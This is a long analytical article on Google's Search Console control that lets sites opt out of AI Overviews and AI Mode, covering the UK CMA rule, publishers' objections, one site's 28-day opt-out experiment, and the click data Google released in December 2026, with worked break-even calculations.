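- **Include:** Google can link to the site in its AI features and use its pages for grounding. This is the default.
- **Exclude:** Google neither links to the site in those features nor uses its pages as input for their answers. The site gets no impressions or visits from them.
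- **Inherit:** this part of the site follows the setting of the larger part that contains it.

The third option exists because Search Console works with "properties". A property can be a whole domain, a subdomain such as blog.example.com, or every address that begins with the same text. A newspaper that wants to protect its investigations but keep its recipes in AI answers could register everything under example.com/investigations/ as a separate property and exclude only that. This makes the control more precise than a single switch for the whole site, but a newspaper that files all its articles in one directory will have to wait for page-level control.

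Inheritance can also cause mistakes. A property without its own setting follows the nearest one above it that has one. If the recipe editor once set the recipes to "include", they will stay in AI answers after the publisher excludes the whole domain. In October, *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google had added information to the settings page about when a smaller property overrides the larger one. Excluding only the addresses that begin with https://www.example.com/ does not cover a mobile site at m.example.com. Excluding the whole domain covers both, unless the mobile site has its own setting.

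Google says a change generally takes effect after a few days, but may take longer for some pages because copies remain in its systems. Data from the first week or so is therefore unreliable for measuring the effect of an opt-out.

Google says it doesn't use the opt-out setting to rank or select pages elsewhere in search. A shop that opts out keeps its adverts and its listings in Merchant Center, the service retailers use to send Google their product details. Google may still use the pages of a site that opts out to help its search systems understand language. The setting doesn't affect AI training, which a site has to refuse separately through Google-Extended.

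On the same page, Google warns that other sites' content will remain in the AI features and "may appear similar to yours". The marketers who advised against opting out had made much the same point.

### From a British test to every country

At first, only some website owners in the UK could see the control. They could change the setting from 3 June, but Google did not start acting on their choices until 17 June, according to Search Engine Journal. By early July, the control was spreading to other countries. Jamie Indigo, who runs technical SEO at the American company Cox Automotive, found it on a US account and wrote on LinkedIn, "I'm not even British and it's not even my birthday!" Schwartz reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* that it had appeared overnight for his own site, but not for every site he could access.

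Google finished rolling out the control on 31 August. Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) wrote "For real this time" and quoted Google's note that all websites worldwide now had it. New reports on impressions in the AI features became available to all sites the same day, but Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* (2026) found that the help pages for those reports still said that not every site had access.

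The CMA had no power to demand a worldwide control, but it had suggested that Google might prefer to comply more broadly to avoid running a separate system for the UK. Google may also have had the European Commission's antitrust investigation in mind. The control has a weaker legal footing outside the UK. Under the CMA's rule, a Danish newspaper can insist that Google keep its articles out of AI answers shown in London, but not in Copenhagen, where most of its readers are.

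### Why sites start inside the AI features

Stuart Forrest, the former Bauer executive, objected to including publishers by default. "If this were opt-in," he told Digiday, Google would have to prove to publishers why they should let it use their content. Instead, each publisher has to work out whether leaving is worth the risk, and in June publishers had no click data to help them decide. Forrest also feared that regulators in Brussels could use Britain's weaker standard to argue that tougher rules were unnecessary.

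Forrest complained that publishers have to do the work of finding out what AI answers are worth to them. The CMA's Will Hayter argued that Google was free to comply with either an opt-in or an opt-out, but this doesn't address Forrest's complaint, because a regulator that lets Google choose the default leaves that work to publishers.

The CMA doesn't really answer him in its written decision either. Several respondents to the consultation, including the owner of the Daily Mail, had asked for an opt-in. The CMA dealt with their request alongside arguments about copyright, replying that its rule was independent of copyright policy, on which the government was still working. That may be a good reason not to settle copyright questions through competition law, but it leaves open whether an opt-in would have given publishers a more meaningful choice. One of the powers the CMA used even concerns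 how a firm presents "options or default settings", but the CMA used it only to make Google explain its controls.

There is still a reasonable case for including sites by default. The CMA puts Google's index at several billion websites, and many of their owners probably never open Search Console. Under an opt-in, those sites would disappear from AI answers, including small business and hobby sites whose owners would have liked the links. It might have been fairer to make every owner who logs in choose once, with no option preselected. The BBC, the Guardian's owner and others had asked for Google to tell publishers about the controls directly, a milder measure. The CMA expects Google to publicise its explanations, but not to contact each publisher.

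### Whether the switch is "cosmetic"

Paul Bannister of Raptive was the harshest critic, telling Digiday that the opt-out was "nonsensical" and that Google was offering publishers "a light switch while keeping the power plant running". He considered the opt-out cosmetic because it controlled only where Google shows AI answers. He said publishers wanted a guaranteed way to keep their content out of AI training and a way to stop Google's AI from using their sites to write answers.

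Google already offers a version of both, though in separate places. The table combines Google's descriptions of the Search Console control and Google-Extended.

| Google's use of a site's pages | Search Console control | Google-Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Links and text in the AI features | Stops it | No effect |
| Grounding answers in the AI features | Stops it | No effect |
| Grounding answers in the Gemini apps | No effect | Stops it |
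| Training Gemini models and the models behind the AI features | No effect | Stops future training |
| Ranking in ordinary search | No effect | No effect |

If Google's description is accurate, Bannister was wrong about grounding. Google says that pages from an excluded site are not "eligible to be used as an input" to an AI answer. A cosmetic switch would hide the link and the site's name but still let the model use the article. Google had made much the same promise on the day it announced the control, so Bannister could have known this before the help page was published.

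He has a better case on training, because the new switch doesn't affect it and a publisher that uses only the switch may think it has refused everything. But a publisher can also refuse future training by blocking Google-Extended. Shehata (2026), in *Top Stories in AI Overviews*, advised most publishers to do that unless they had a paid agreement with Google or a strategic reason to let it train on their work, since blocking Google-Extended doesn't hurt them in search. He urged much more caution with the Search Console switch. This advice seems sound for a site that objects mainly to training, but it doesn't help one that objects to AI Overviews.

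Even with both controls set, a publisher does not get the guarantee Bannister wanted. The CMA confirms in its notes that Google doesn't have to remove content its models have already learned from. Jason Kint, the head of Digital Content Next, complained to Digiday that the ruling did nothing about the "vast amount of protected content" Google had already used. He put more hope in the American courts, where the publisher Penske is suing Google.

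What Google has agreed to do about fine-tuning may also fall short of the rule. Google told the CMA that it could keep withheld content out of the models "exclusively used" to write answers in its AI features, but the rule covers any model used to write them. During the consultation, Google had argued that the same fine-tuned models also help with ranking. If many of its models do both jobs, its promise could exclude many of the models the rule covers. The CMA removed related passages from the published decision as confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the difference matters. It would be useful for the first compliance report to clear this up.

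Bannister's power plant comparison is fair for one part of the arrangement. Googlebot still collects every page, and publishers have to trust Google to keep those pages away from its AI systems. This reliance on trust was the argument for separate crawlers, which the CMA had rejected.

### One switch for several features

Dicker objected mainly that Google had put AI Overviews and AI Mode under one switch. A publisher may be willing to appear in a short summary above the ordinary results but not in AI Mode, where the ordinary results are gone. Or it may dislike both but feel unable to leave AI Overviews because they are so prominent. Dicker told Digiday that Google might eventually add Discover to the same switch, "knowing full well" that many publishers depend on it and could not then opt out.

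Google had argued to the CMA before the ruling that people move between AI Overviews and AI Mode without starting again, so the two increasingly work as one. The CMA accepted that separate controls could be effective, but thought they might be more onerous for Google and make the choice too complicated for publishers. It had also seen no evidence that they were necessary. The concern about complexity is not very convincing, because large publishers had asked for the extra settings and Google could have kept a single switch for everyone else.

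Dicker's fear about Discover had already partly come true. The switch covers AI summaries in Discover, but not the ordinary cards that show a publisher's headline and picture. According to Shehata, many publishers that NewzDash works with get 70% or more of their Google traffic from Discover. Google is adding AI summaries and grouped stories to the feed, and a publisher that refuses the summary also loses the link beneath it. As Google uses AI in more of the feed, publishers that opt out will lose more traffic, even if the switch never changes.

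The CMA's rule doesn't obviously prevent this. Google must not disadvantage a site that opts out, but only in the parts of search outside the AI features. Google must also extend the control to new AI features as it releases them. This keeps a publisher's content out of uses it has refused, but it also removes the publisher from each part of search that Google converts to AI, and the rule doesn't limit those conversions.

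### Top Stories inside AI Overviews

The same thing has started to happen on the results page. In June, Google began moving some Top Stories rows into AI Overviews, so a publisher that opts out might lose links it had never thought of as part of Google's AI. NewzDash found that 15.5% of the Top Stories rows it tracked in the US and 17.46% in the UK were inside an AI Overview.

The averages conceal large differences between subjects, according to the figures Shehata published in July.

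| Subject | Share of Top Stories rows inside an AI Overview, UK | Share in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 31.5% | 35.1% |
| Sport | 21.1% | 16.5% |
| World news | 18.9% | 31.8% |
| Business | 17.3% | 17.5% |
| National news | 16.1% | 20.8% |
| Breaking news and main headlines | 15.9% | 11.2% |
| Technology | 11.1% | 18.3% |
| Health | None | 1.5% |
| Science | No figure | 1.1% |

If a British celebrity magazine appeared in 1,000 of these rows and matched the entertainment average, about 315 of its appearances would be inside AI Overviews. A health site would have almost none there. NewzDash doesn't know why the subjects differ so much, though Google may be more cautious about medical news.

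Shehata's article gives no sample size, but Tobitt (2026), in *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries*, reported that the analysis included more than 17 million Top Stories over the 30 days to 28 July. NewzDash checked results from more than 40 countries and found the new format only in the US and the UK. Neither source breaks the sample down by country or subject, so some rows in the table could rest on far fewer results than others. The overall rates are unlikely to be flukes, but they describe trending topics that a news-tracking company chose to follow in the format's first weeks, and Google may have changed the mix since.

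The format is easy enough to find. Tobitt found it on the first attempt, when a search for "Burnham social care" on 30 July returned an AI Overview with a row of links beneath its opening sentence, including articles from the BBC, the Guardian and Caring Times.

At the end of July, it was still uncertain whether opting out removes a site from these rows. Shehata thought it would "almost certainly" do so, because Google says it won't link to excluded sites anywhere in its AI features. But Google had not confirmed this for Top Stories, and NewzDash was planning to test it. Google could keep the row where it is and fill the gap with a rival's article, or it could move the row back to its old place, where the excluded site would again be eligible. The first seems much more likely, since Google has little reason to rearrange a page when only one of many suitable newspapers has opted out.

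No one had figures either on whether people click more on Top Stories inside an AI Overview than below it. Shehata expects that they do, because readers no longer have to scroll past the summary. If he is right, a news site that opts out may lose more clicks from these rows than from the small links in the summary. The CMA's ban on penalties also seems not to cover this loss, because the rows are part of an AI feature. A publisher could still complain that Google moved ordinary news links there to make opting out more damaging, but it would have to show that this was the purpose. Google can point to an innocent reason, since publishers had long asked it to make links in AI answers more prominent.

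### What low use would mean

Bannister doubted that anyone would use the switch, and Forrest feared that Google would present low use as proof that publishers were content. Digiday's interviews with two executives, neither of whom sounded content or ruled out leaving, suggest other reasons for staying in. Thomas Lue Lytzen, who runs advertising sales and technology at the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, thought many publishers would stay because "they fear the unknown". Phil Andraos, general manager of Reuters Digital, said that with enough data "we could make that decision very quickly". Without it, he expected a slower evaluation and probably some testing.

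Digiday also described a private meeting in May between Google's search executives and about 80 large publishers. Someone asked why publishers should keep producing work for a platform that wants to be "the destination rather than the highway", and got no clear answer. One executive who was there said that almost every large publisher had now modeled what would happen if it left Google's index altogether. This is one person's account, and modeling an exit doesn't mean a publisher will leave. But publishers that are happy with AI search would have little reason to do this modeling.

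Some people in the industry were keener to try the control. Tobitt reported that Josh Muncke, head of generative AI at The Economist, called it "another pathway for us to test and experiment" at Press Gazette's AI event in July.

The CMA will count opt-outs but does not plan to treat them as a simple measure of satisfaction. It will also ask publishers about barriers to using the control and follow their traffic. It told Parliament in a letter that it would watch whether the rule was delivering "meaningful control". It did not adopt several respondents' suggestion that publishers be able to record why they had withheld their content.

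Google's first report, due on 3 January 2027, should contain the first official count of sites that have opted out. The count will cover a period that ends on the day click data falls due, three months before the deadline for page-level control. Because publishers have reasons to wait before opting out, a low count would be weak evidence that they like AI Overviews. A high count would be more informative, since it would mean that many sites had opted out anyway.

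## One site that opted out for 28 days

Cyrus Shepard, an SEO specialist who writes the newsletter Zyppy Signal, wanted to know how much traffic he would lose by using the opt-out control, so he took his site out of Google's AI features for 28 days and then put it back. In *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (2026), he estimated that those features supplied about 21% of the site's clicks from Google Search. He attributed another 2% to AI citations boosting the site's ordinary listings, but his evidence for that is much weaker.

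Unlike Agarwal and Sen, who hid the whole summary, Shepard removed one site and left Google's AI answers in place for everyone else.

In *How AI Overviews Shift Traffic From Publishers to Google*, Shepard had warned of the danger to publishers and accused Google of greed. But he also publishes advice on winning AI citations, so a finding that they are valuable suits him. Before giving any results, he warned that this was one experiment on one site and that other sites' figures could be very different.

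### How fast the control worked

Before the trial, Shepard's site had 500 to 1,000 impressions a day in the AI features, about 10% of its total in Google Search. These impressions fell to zero within an hour after he opted out and returned almost as fast when he opted back in.

The control worked much faster than the few days Google tells site owners to expect. A newspaper with a million pages might wait longer. Still, the quick return is useful to anyone considering a trial, because it limits the damage from a mistake.

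Shepard also showed the results of one search before and after he opted out. Before, his site had three links in the AI answer and ranked first in the ordinary results. Afterwards, the three links were gone, but the site still ranked first. This fits Google's promise that it doesn't use the setting to rank sites, but a single search is weak evidence. A drop of one or two places on other searches would be easy to miss, and it would distort Shepard's estimate because his method can mistake clicks lost through lower rankings for clicks lost from AI features.

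### How Shepard estimated the clicks

During the trial, Search Console still didn't report clicks from AI features separately. But Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) confirms that the overall performance report includes data from those features, so Shepard could look for the missing clicks in the total.

Shepard compared total clicks while the site was in the AI features with total clicks while it was out. At the middle of his range, the site had 750 AI impressions a day and 7,500 impressions in all. At his overall click-through rate of 0.4%, that is 30 clicks a day. If the total fell to 23.25 when the site left, the AI features had been supplying the missing 6.75:

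(30 − 23.25) ÷ 750 = 0.9%

These click counts are approximate because they come from his rounded rates. Shepard himself estimated the click-through rate in AI features at about 0.9%, with a reasonable range of 0.7% to 1.1%.

His figure for the share of clicks is consistent with this. A tenth of impressions at 0.9%, against 0.4% overall, gives:

10% × 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 22.5%

Rounding can explain the gap between 22.5% and Shepard's 21%. For instance, if the overall rate was 0.43%, the share is 21%. But the share is less certain than the "20-23%" in his heading, because the ends of his range for the click-through rate, 0.7% and 1.1%, give shares of 17.5% and 27.5%.

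Shepard emphasizes that the AI links had more than double his normal click-through rate. This comparison makes the AI links look better than they are, because his normal rate of 0.4% is an average over all his listings, presumably including many so far down the results that few people saw them. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the first ordinary result got about 12 clicks per 100 searches even when a summary appeared above it. A link in an AI answer seems to have a higher click-through rate than this site's average listing but a far lower one than a top listing.

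The 0.9% is still high for a single site. Pew found in 2025 that people clicked a link inside a summary on about 1% of visits, counting every site the summary cited. Shepard's figure also covers AI Mode, which Pew's does not, and a site with three links in one answer has more chances to be clicked than most sites.

The subtraction measures the net loss. Some people who would have clicked the site's link in an AI answer probably clicked its ordinary listing instead, so the drop doesn't include them. The AI links may therefore have received more than 0.9%, but the net figure is the useful one for an owner deciding whether to opt out. Publishers had hoped that opting out would win back readers who would otherwise stop at the summary. If Shepard regained any of these readers, they were too few to make up for the clicks he lost.

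### Whether chance could explain the fall

A site with 20 to 40 clicks a day is small, and its monthly clicks will vary by chance. If people click independently, a count that averages N typically varies by about √N, and the difference between two counts typically varies by about the square root of their sum.

The table applies this to two 28-day periods, one with the site in the AI features and one with it opted out, using the bottom, middle and top of Shepard's range.

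| AI impressions a day | All clicks in 28 days, opted in | Clicks lost by leaving, at 0.9% | Typical chance variation | Clicks from a 2.3% lift to ordinary listings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 560 | 126 | 32 | 10 |
| 750 | 840 | 189 | 39 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1,120 | 252 | 45 | 20 |

In the middle row, the loss of 189 clicks is nearly five times the typical chance variation, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The size of the loss is much less certain. The usual 95% margin is about twice the typical variation, which puts the loss between 113 and 265 clicks, or 13% to 32% of the total. The matching click-through rates are about 0.5% and 1.3%, a wider range than Shepard's. He could have narrowed the range by comparing the 28 days with a longer period before or after, but real clicks tend to come in bursts, such as when a newsletter mentions an article, which would widen it.

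### The "halo effect"

Shepard didn't expect the second finding. He reports that the site's ordinary listings had a click-through rate about 2.3% higher when the site appeared in AI Overviews, and that the effect was strongest for the pages most visible in AI answers. He calls this a "halo effect" and suggests that people trust a site more when they see it twice on a page. He found the data "pretty compelling", but *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) more accurately calls the lift only "possible".

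A 2.3% lift is about 15 clicks in the middle row of the table, well under half the typical chance variation. For a lift that small to equal the 95% margin, the site would need about 14,500 ordinary clicks in each period. At around 23 clicks a day, that would take about 20 months in the AI features and another 20 out of them.

More traffic alone wouldn't separate the clicks that came through AI links from any that came from the lift, because the fall in total clicks combines the two. Fifteen clicks over 21,000 AI impressions is 0.07 percentage points, so there was no lift if the true click-through rate in AI features was 0.97% instead of 0.9%. Shepard's range, which goes up to 1.1%, includes that rate.

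Page-level data could help separate the two effects. After an opt-out, two pages with the same number of AI impressions should lose about the same number of clicks from AI links, even if one is popular in ordinary search and the other is rarely found there. But only the popular page has many ordinary clicks for a halo to boost. With enough pages of both kinds, an analyst could estimate each effect.

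Shepard's finding that the effect was strongest on the most AI-visible pages is a step in this direction. But the same pattern would appear if he had counted some AI clicks as ordinary ones, since those pages also had the most AI clicks to miscount. His site is also small for this kind of analysis. If it had 100 pages, 30 clicks a day would average about two per page per week. He also couldn't look at individual searches in the AI report, which didn't list queries, as Search Engine Journal noted in August.

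A halo would also have to raise clicks by more than 2.3% where it applies, because it can only work where the site appears in both the AI answer and the ordinary results. That is at most about one in nine of the site's ordinary impressions. If those listings drew clicks at the average rate, their clicks would have to rise by about 20% to lift the site's total ordinary clicks by 2.3%. They probably rank higher than average and draw more clicks, so a smaller rise would probably be enough.

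Seer Interactive's figures, which Cohen and Davies used, had already shown that cited sites do better in ordinary results. Tracy McDonald, who led Seer's study, said it could not prove that citations were the cause. Shepard's design is better for testing this because he compared a site with itself. Taken at face value, his result suggests that citations cause only a small part of the gap Seer found.

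### One site and no control group

Shepard had no similar site that stayed in the AI features during the same 28 days, so he could not tell how his clicks would have changed without the opt-out. Readers may have been busier that month, or Google may have changed its rankings.

Such changes would have to be large to explain the main result. A 5% seasonal dip would remove about 42 clicks, which is less than a quarter of the 189 but nearly three times the supposed halo. Because Shepard returned to the AI features, the trial can be compared with the average of the weeks before and after it. That would remove most of any steady rise or fall in interest, since the two periods would differ from the trial in opposite directions. Only a dip that began and ended at about the same time as the opt-out could be mistaken for the full effect. The trial also lasted exactly four weeks, so weekends don't distort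 the comparison if the other period is a whole number of weeks too.

Pages that never appeared in AI answers could serve as a control group, though an imperfect one, because Google presumably cites some kinds of page more than others. If their clicks held steady while clicks on the other pages fell, the drop would be hard to explain by season.

A bigger limitation for other publishers is that Shepard's site is about SEO and he has worked hard to win AI citations, which he says may be why so many of its clicks came from AI search. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links in summaries received about 8% of clicks to outside websites. That average comes from ordinary people's desktop searches, so it isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that Shepard's 21% is well above what a typical site should expect to lose. His readers may also be unusual, since people who study search for a living are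 probably more likely than most to check which pages an AI answer cites.

A newspaper might have other losses that this trial couldn't measure, from Top Stories rows inside AI Overviews and AI summaries in Discover.

### Other tests

Southern (2026), in *Google AI Impressions Moved With No Clear Traffic Change In 10 Tests*, reported on page changes tested by SearchPilot, a company that runs SEO experiments. Most of the changes that moved AI impressions had no clear effect on search traffic. The pages stayed in the AI features throughout, so these were not tests of opting out, and the results only seem to contradict Shepard's.

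Shepard's and SearchPilot's results are compatible if the changes in AI impressions in SearchPilot's tests were modest. On a site where AI features supply 21% of clicks, a 20% rise in AI impressions would add about 4% to total clicks, which many tests would miss. Removing every AI impression, as Shepard did, has a much larger effect that is easier to measure. The SearchPilot results still make it less likely that small gains in AI visibility bring large gains in traffic.

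Shehata announced in July that NewzDash would test whether publishers that opt out disappear from the Top Stories rows inside AI Overviews but remain eligible for the separate Top Stories rows. The test would measure where links appear, so a publisher would still need click data to calculate how many visits it lost.

A larger publisher could avoid Shepard's main problem by excluding only part of its site. Search Engine Journal suggested starting with a single section, such as opinion, and Shehata made a similar proposal. The rest of the site would be a control group, because a quiet month should affect both parts. The comparison would be better if the publisher chose the excluded section at random from several similar ones. Google might replace an excluded article with one from another section of the same site, and the site's total would then understate the excluded section's loss.

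More traffic would also help. At 100,000 clicks a day, click totals for two 28-day periods typically differ by less than 0.1% by chance, so chance alone could not hide a 2.3% lift. News events would be a bigger problem, because an election or a royal wedding can change a newspaper's traffic by far more than 2.3%.

Some of the publishers best placed to run such a trial were holding back in the autumn. Abu-Fadel named two, the Daily Mail and Trusted Reviews, that wanted Google's click data first. Tobitt wrote in July that Google had reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opted out of AI Overviews. If that is right, a publisher with one of these deals could lose income from it during a 28-day trial, which could be a far bigger loss than a month of clicks from AI answers.

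## How publishers can weigh the choice with click data

By autumn 2026, publishers in every country could leave Google's AI features, but Google still showed them only how often their pages appeared there, not how often anyone clicked. "Everyone is holding off," said Chris Dicker, whose company Candr Media owns the product review site Trusted Reviews. According to Abu-Fadel's summary of Digiday's coverage, Dicker thought publishers didn't want to switch off a large part of their activity without knowing how much traffic it brought. Josh Muncke of The Economist Group had sounded keen on the opt-out control in July, but his team had not tested it either. He wanted to make "more structured, data-driven calls".

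Carly Steven of the Daily Mail gave another reason for caution at Digiday's Media Strategies event in London in October, when she said it still mattered "that we're on the surfaces where users are". A year earlier, in Digiday's *Daily Mail says Google AI Overviews have killed click-throughs*, she put the paper's average click-through rate 80-90% lower on searches with an AI Overview than on searches without one, counting only searches where the Mail ranked on the first page. In May 2025 she had put the gap at 56%.

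Like Pew's figures, hers compare different searches, so AI Overviews may not have caused the whole gap. Even if they did, the Mail might still lose by opting out, because Google would keep the summary and, as Search Engine Land put it, "surface someone else".

David Buttle, who founded SPUR, a coalition of publishers working on AI standards, thinks Google wants to send publishers enough traffic that they stay in AI search voluntarily and it doesn't have to offer them anything else. Google had recently made links in its AI answers more prominent and added rows of timely articles. It was also promoting Preferred Sources, which lets people choose publishers they want to see more often, and said that use of the feature had grown sevenfold in 2026.

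These changes fit Buttle's theory, but they would look much the same if Google were simply responding to years of complaints about hidden links. Whatever Google's motive, a publisher has more to lose by opting out if AI answers send it more readers.

Dicker expected the click data to arrive shortly before Black Friday, when a product review site would be reluctant to change its visibility on Google. It arrived four days after Black Friday.

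### What Google released on 1 December

Google gave publishers little warning. On 2 November, it had nothing to announce about AI click data, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*. On 29 November, an anonymous source told Schwartz that the data would come within weeks, and he guessed that Google would start with a few users under non-disclosure agreements (*Google Search Console To Add Click Data For Generative AI Features Report*, Schwartz, 2026). Two days later, and two days before the UK deadline, Google began giving the data to sites worldwide, although the CMA could demand it only for searches in the UK.

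Schwartz (2026), in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, described three additions to the AI reports in Search Console:

- **Clicks and click-through rate.** Google counts each visit to the site from an AI feature as a click.
- **Query groups.** Google sorts searches into topics and shows a site which topics it appeared for. It says it can't show the searches themselves for privacy reasons, because so many of them are unique.
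- **AI impression share.** In Google's advertising reports, impression share means the number of times an advert appeared divided by the number of times it could have. If the new figure works in the same way, a publisher could see how often Google passes it over.

Only the first was live that day. The other two were still coming, according to *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026).

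AI Overviews and AI Mode share one set of figures, and Discover has a separate report. Dicker wanted to judge the two AI features separately and still can't. But the opt-out control covers both, so the combined figure is the right one for the choice publishers have now.

Large publishers will find the reports awkward to use because Google has not added the new figures to the Search Console API, which other software uses to collect search data. Staff have to export the figures by hand.

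### Google's claim about half of sites

Mrinalini Loew of Google announced the data in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (2026), which included two favourable statistics. She wrote that AI features send "billions of clicks to the web every week", and that half of the sites that get impressions in them every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall.

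Google's Nick Fox had already used the first figure in July, when Southern (2026), in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data*, noted that nobody could check it. Nobody outside Google can check it still, because each site sees only its own clicks. It also doesn't show how many clicks the same searches would have produced without AI answers.

The 50% claim doesn't show that a typical site gets a higher click-through rate in AI features, because the other half of these sites get the same rate or a lower one. It also doesn't include the size of the differences, so half the sites could be slightly ahead and the rest far behind.

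*Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) covers about ten sites with a combined 165 million AI impressions and roughly 250,000 clicks, an overall click-through rate of 0.15%. Individual rates ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%. Counting each site equally, half had rates of 1% or above. The overall rate mostly reflects one huge site, which had 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks, for a rate of about 0.11%. The other sites together had a rate of about 0.66%, nearly six times as high.

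At the rates Schwartz found, a million AI impressions could bring anywhere from 900 to 47,400 clicks, which shows why publishers were unhappy with impressions alone. When Google launched the impression reports in June, the SEO consultant Natalie Arney said they showed what publishers would lose by walking through the "exit door", according to Search Engine Journal, but the reports did not include clicks.

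Other early checks gave mixed results. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reported that the combined AI rate for ten sites was less than half their rate in web search. In *Search Console AI Clicks* (Sanchez, 2026), the marketing agency BlakSheep Creative reported that AI features had the higher rate on most of its clients' sites, which belong to small businesses. The agency sells search marketing, so it has an interest in that result. Schwartz polled SEO specialists on X and LinkedIn, and slightly more of them reported a higher rate in the main report than in the AI report. These results are all compatible with Google's 50%, especially if large sites tend to do worse in AI features than small ones.

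Google is also comparing a part with the whole. The overall performance report already includes the AI data, as Google explained in June. This doesn't change which rate is higher, provided both reports count impressions in the same way, but it makes the gap look smaller. Schwartz's own site had a rate of 0.7% in AI features and 0.4% overall. If a tenth of its impressions came from AI features, its other listings had a rate of:

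(0.4% − 0.1 × 0.7%) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.37%

His site, like Shepard's, is about SEO, and it shows a pattern similar to the one Shepard had to estimate by subtraction (about 0.9% against 0.4%). Google's own count therefore makes Shepard's estimate a little more believable for sites about SEO.

### How the mix of pages can reverse the result

A site's overall click-through rate can be lower in AI features than in regular search, even if the rate is higher for most of its pages. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages*, found this pattern when comparing the same pages in both reports. Homepages are the exception because many people reach them by searching for a site's name, and most of those people intend to click.

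| Invented example | Ordinary impressions | Ordinary clicks | AI impressions | AI clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homepage | 10,000 | 3,000 (30%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Articles | 90,000 | 900 (1%) | 9,800 | 147 (1.5%) |
| Whole site | 100,000 | 3,900 (3.9%) | 10,000 | 167 (1.7%) |

On this site's articles, AI links have a click-through rate 50% higher than ordinary listings. But the homepage raises the ordinary average so much that the site as a whole seems to do badly in AI features, and it would fall in the less favorable half of Google's statistic. An editor deciding about articles should exclude the homepage data.

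### Why a good click-through rate can hide a loss of visits

A click-through rate is a ratio, so it doesn't show whether a site has more readers than before. Suppose a site appears in 10,000 searches a month and gets 400 clicks. Google then adds AI Overviews to half of those searches and cites the site in 2,000 of them. The ordinary listings now get 280 clicks and the AI links get 60. (These figures are invented too.)

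The AI links have a click-through rate of 3%, compared with about 2.8% overall (340 clicks from 12,000 impressions). The site would count towards Google's favourable 50%, even though it has lost 60 visits a month, or 15%.

A site's click-through rate can also fall without the site losing readers. Search Engine Land described cases in which clicks stayed flat while impressions grew.

Total clicks are closer to what a publisher cares about, though they don't show why traffic changed. Rijo (2026), in *AI Overviews cut a French site's daily clicks from 750 to 400*, reported figures from the SEO consultant Glenn Gabe for five French sites. One fell from 750 clicks a day to 400 and another from about 80 to 25, while two held steady. Rijo's headline blamed AI Overviews, but the article asked whether Search Console data could prove that, which it can't. Even if every search that led to the first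 site had gained an AI Overview, its 47% fall would be larger than the average effect in the experiment that hid them. Something else may have contributed, or AI Overviews may have affected this site unusually strongly.

### The first analysis of publishers' figures

On the day the data came out, Steven Wilson-Beales, who writes a newsletter for publishers, compared two periods on several sites. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026), he reported that AI impressions in Search rose on every site, but click-through rates fell on most. The click-through rate in AI features was usually, but not always, below the site's overall rate. Google's 50% claim was not true of most of the sites he checked.

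His sites are not a representative sample of the web, as he said, so his result doesn't contradict Google. Without the size of each change, it also doesn't show whether AI clicks rose or fell. If impressions rose by 50%, for example, a site would get 20% more AI clicks if its click-through rate fell by 20%, but 10% fewer if the rate fell by 40%.

On the typical site Wilson-Beales looked at, AI features supplied a noticeable minority of the clicks from web search. The gap between visibility and clicks was much wider in Discover, where AI features made up a large part of the visibility of most of the publishers' sites but a much smaller part of their clicks. He suggested that readers may get enough from the AI summary to move on, or that Google may show these summaries on stories that would have earned few clicks anyway. It isn't possible to tell from the report which explanation is right.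 Google also doesn't say in its help pages whether the main Discover totals include the AI figures, so he advised publishers not to add or subtract the two.

This may be his most important finding for many publishers, because Discover sends them more readers than web search does. If Discover's AI summaries bring few clicks, a publisher that opts out of them loses few clicks. But the summaries may still be taking readers from the stories beneath them, and a site that opts out has no guarantee that Google will show its ordinary card instead.

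He also split the most-clicked AI pages on two sites by age. Recent articles had the higher click-through rate on both, but they also did better in ordinary search, so AI may not explain the difference. Older articles still brought a useful share of the AI clicks. That matters to a publisher planning to leave its archive in AI answers and withdraw its news, or the reverse.

### A break-even calculation

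Let A be the number of clicks a site gets from AI features in a month. Wilson-Beales calls these clicks "exposed" if the site opts out. The site wouldn't lose all of them, because some of those readers would still find it through its ordinary listing. If their share is s, the site would lose (1 − s)A clicks a month by opting out.

The site may also win back readers who would otherwise have read the AI answer and stopped. If it wins back R of them, opting out pays in clicks only if:

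R > (1 − s)A

The break-even point for opting out can look low. In the experiment that hid AI Overviews, websites got about 25 fewer clicks per 100 searches when a summary appeared, even counting the three or so that came through its links. If 40% of the people who used those links would have come anyway, websites that opted out would lose 1.8 clicks per 100 searches. They would need to recover only about 7% of the missing 25 to break even.

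But those websites regained their clicks only because the summary disappeared. For a site that opts out alone, R may be close to zero. Shepard's site didn't win back enough readers to break even.

A count of clicks also doesn't show how much each click is worth. The next example, again with invented monthly figures, compares two sites. The first earns its money from advertising. The second sells subscriptions at a profit of £100 each, and its publisher fears that some people don't subscribe because AI answers give them what they would have paid for.

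| Invented monthly figures | Ad-funded site | Subscription site |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks from AI features (A) | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Share who would come anyway (s) | 40% | 40% |
| Clicks lost by leaving, (1 − s)A | 60,000 | 12,000 |
| Readers won back (R) | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Net change in clicks | −40,000 | −8,000 |
| Average value of a click | 2p | 5p |
| Change in income from clicks | −£800 | −£400 |
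| Extra subscriptions from withholding content | None | 10, worth £1,000 |
| Result before licensing | −£800 | +£600 |

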